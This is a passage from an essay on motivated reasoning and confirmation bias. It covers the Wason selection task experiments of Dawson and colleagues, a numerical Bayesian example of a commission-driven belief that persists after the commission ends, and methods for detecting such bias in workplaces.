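A wish can also counteract confirmation bias and improve a person's reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) used another of Peter Wason's puzzles in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test it. The answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About one person in five gets this right. Most people overlook the 7, and many choose the 4, even though any letter behind it would fit the rule.

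Dawson and colleagues gave 44 students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, which put nearly all of them clearly at one end of the scale or the other. Each student then tested a claim that, in a study of monks and rabbis, everyone at one particular end of the scale had died early. The four cards now showed a high score, a low score, an early death and a late death. Of the students whom the claim threatened, 46 per cent chose the two correct cards, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

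A second experiment, with 80 students, used stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". Students were right 52 per cent of the time when the stereotype was unflattering to their own group, and 16 per cent otherwise. Flattering stereotypes about their own group didn't help, so familiarity with the subject alone doesn't explain the difference.

Dawson and colleagues' explanation is that people who like a claim implicitly ask whether they *can* believe it and look for something that agrees with it, while people who dislike it ask whether they *must* believe it and look for an exception. Looking for an exception happens to be the correct method on this puzzle. By contrast, offering people money for the right answer had helped little in Wason's experience.

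So having a stake in a conclusion doesn't always make confirmation bias worse. Sinclair's editor, whose salary gave him a reason to reject the pension plan, might have found real errors in it that its supporters had missed. He would be less likely to find errors in his own paper's alternative.

It is less certain that the wish alone improved the students' choices. Dawson and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Pollard and Evans in which people also did better when they knew or strongly suspected that a rule was false. A woman who drives well may be offended by the claim "all women are bad drivers" and also have more reason than most to think it untrue. An experimenter could better separate wanting a rule to be false from suspecting that it is by paying some people if a meaningless rule about letters and numbers turned out to be false.

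### Stakes that turn into beliefs

Researchers disagree about which bias includes the other. Liu treats wishful thinking as a kind of confirmation bias, while *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) treats confirmation bias as a type of motivated reasoning. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also reflects real doubt about whether people cling to an opinion because they want to have been right. Someone with no money or party at stake may still want this, especially if she has defended the opinion in public.

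Confirmation bias need not come from pride. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* describes a proposal that making a choice directs people's attention to evidence consistent with it. That could happen even to someone who would be happy to learn that she had chosen wrongly. An experiment could help to test whether pride is the cause by giving people an opinion they had no part in forming and offering them a small reward if it turned out to be wrong. If they still favoured it, pride would be an unlikely explanation.

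A stake can also create a belief that confirmation bias strengthens after the stake is gone. Suppose a new financial adviser has no opinion on whether expensive funds beat cheap ones, so her odds are 1. In her first month, a commission gives her a w of 1.5, which raises her odds to 1.5, or 60 per cent. The commission then stops, and she alternates between favourable articles, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and unfavourable ones, each with a ratio of 1/2. These should cancel out, but her ordinary confirmation bias multiplies each ratio by 1.5 in favour of whatever she currently thinks. A favourable article therefore triples her odds, while an unfavourable one cuts them by only a quarter. After three of each, her odds are about 17 to 1, or 94 per cent.

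The commission moved her by 10 points and confirmation bias moved her by another 34, but the commission determined which opinion her confirmation bias strengthened. Without the commission, she could have ended up nearly as sure of the opposite if the first article she read had been unfavourable.

Real people's beliefs outlast the stakes that produced them, at least for a while, as the student debaters' beliefs did. The same may be true of the Canadian advisers who kept buying expensive funds after leaving the industry, unless commissions never affected their beliefs.

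Thaler found signs of the same process in people's political beliefs. On the topics where he expected motivated reasoning, people trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them. He infers that the direction of a person's error is a clue to her motive, since years of reading the news while wanting the same thing to be true should bias her beliefs in that direction.

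This also affects whether updating from a strong prior counts as honest. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that weighing new evidence against old is a sound policy only if the person acquired the old evidence soundly. The adviser could apply Bayes' rule perfectly from her second month on, and her answers would still reflect any bias she picked up from the commission in her first month.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

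An employer or regulator who wanted to use these methods on real people would find some of them easier to borrow than others.

| Method | What it could separate at work | What it would leave mixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare people whose beliefs and pay conflict** | Pay from confirmation bias, if someone recorded their beliefs before the pay began | Pay from whatever made a sceptic take the job |
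| **Ask for a median guess, then say "higher" or "lower"** | A present wish from an existing belief | Salary from pride, loyalty or politics |
| **Vary when people learn their side** | The effect of having a side from honest updating | A wish to believe from attention to useful evidence |
| **Ask about a result before it arrives** | Resistance to bad news from a strong prior | Resistance from reasonable doubt about the report |
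| **Measure beliefs and wishes separately** | Which of them better predicts a biased judgement | Which of them came first |

The median method would work best in other settings, because it needs no record of what people thought before they were hired. A mining company could ask its geologists for a median estimate of the gold in a deposit, then tell each of them that an unnamed source, equally likely to be always right or always wrong, says the true amount is higher or lower. If they believed "higher" more readily than "lower", and geologists with no stake in the site did not, their priors about the deposit could not explain the difference. The company would still not know whether they were protecting their salaries or their reputations, unless it could compare them with people who had only one of these at stake. It also would not know how much the same motive had affected their original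 estimates.

Varying the order suits only new cases, for the same reason that hiding a commission does: people must not yet know their side.

Comparing believers with sceptics is difficult because there are few sceptics to study. Geologists who think a site is worthless will usually look for another job. Those who stay may be unusual, perhaps because they care less about money or are better at ignoring it.

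Employers sometimes bring pay into conflict with established opinion when they change what they pay for. Suppose a firm has paid its advisers for years to sell fund A, then moves the commission to fund B. The advisers still think well of A but now earn their commission on B. If they soon start putting their own savings into B, although nothing new has come out about either fund, confirmation bias cannot explain the change. If they still prefer A, the result is harder to interpret. The commission may never have influenced their opinions, or it may have done so years ago, when they first came to think well of A.
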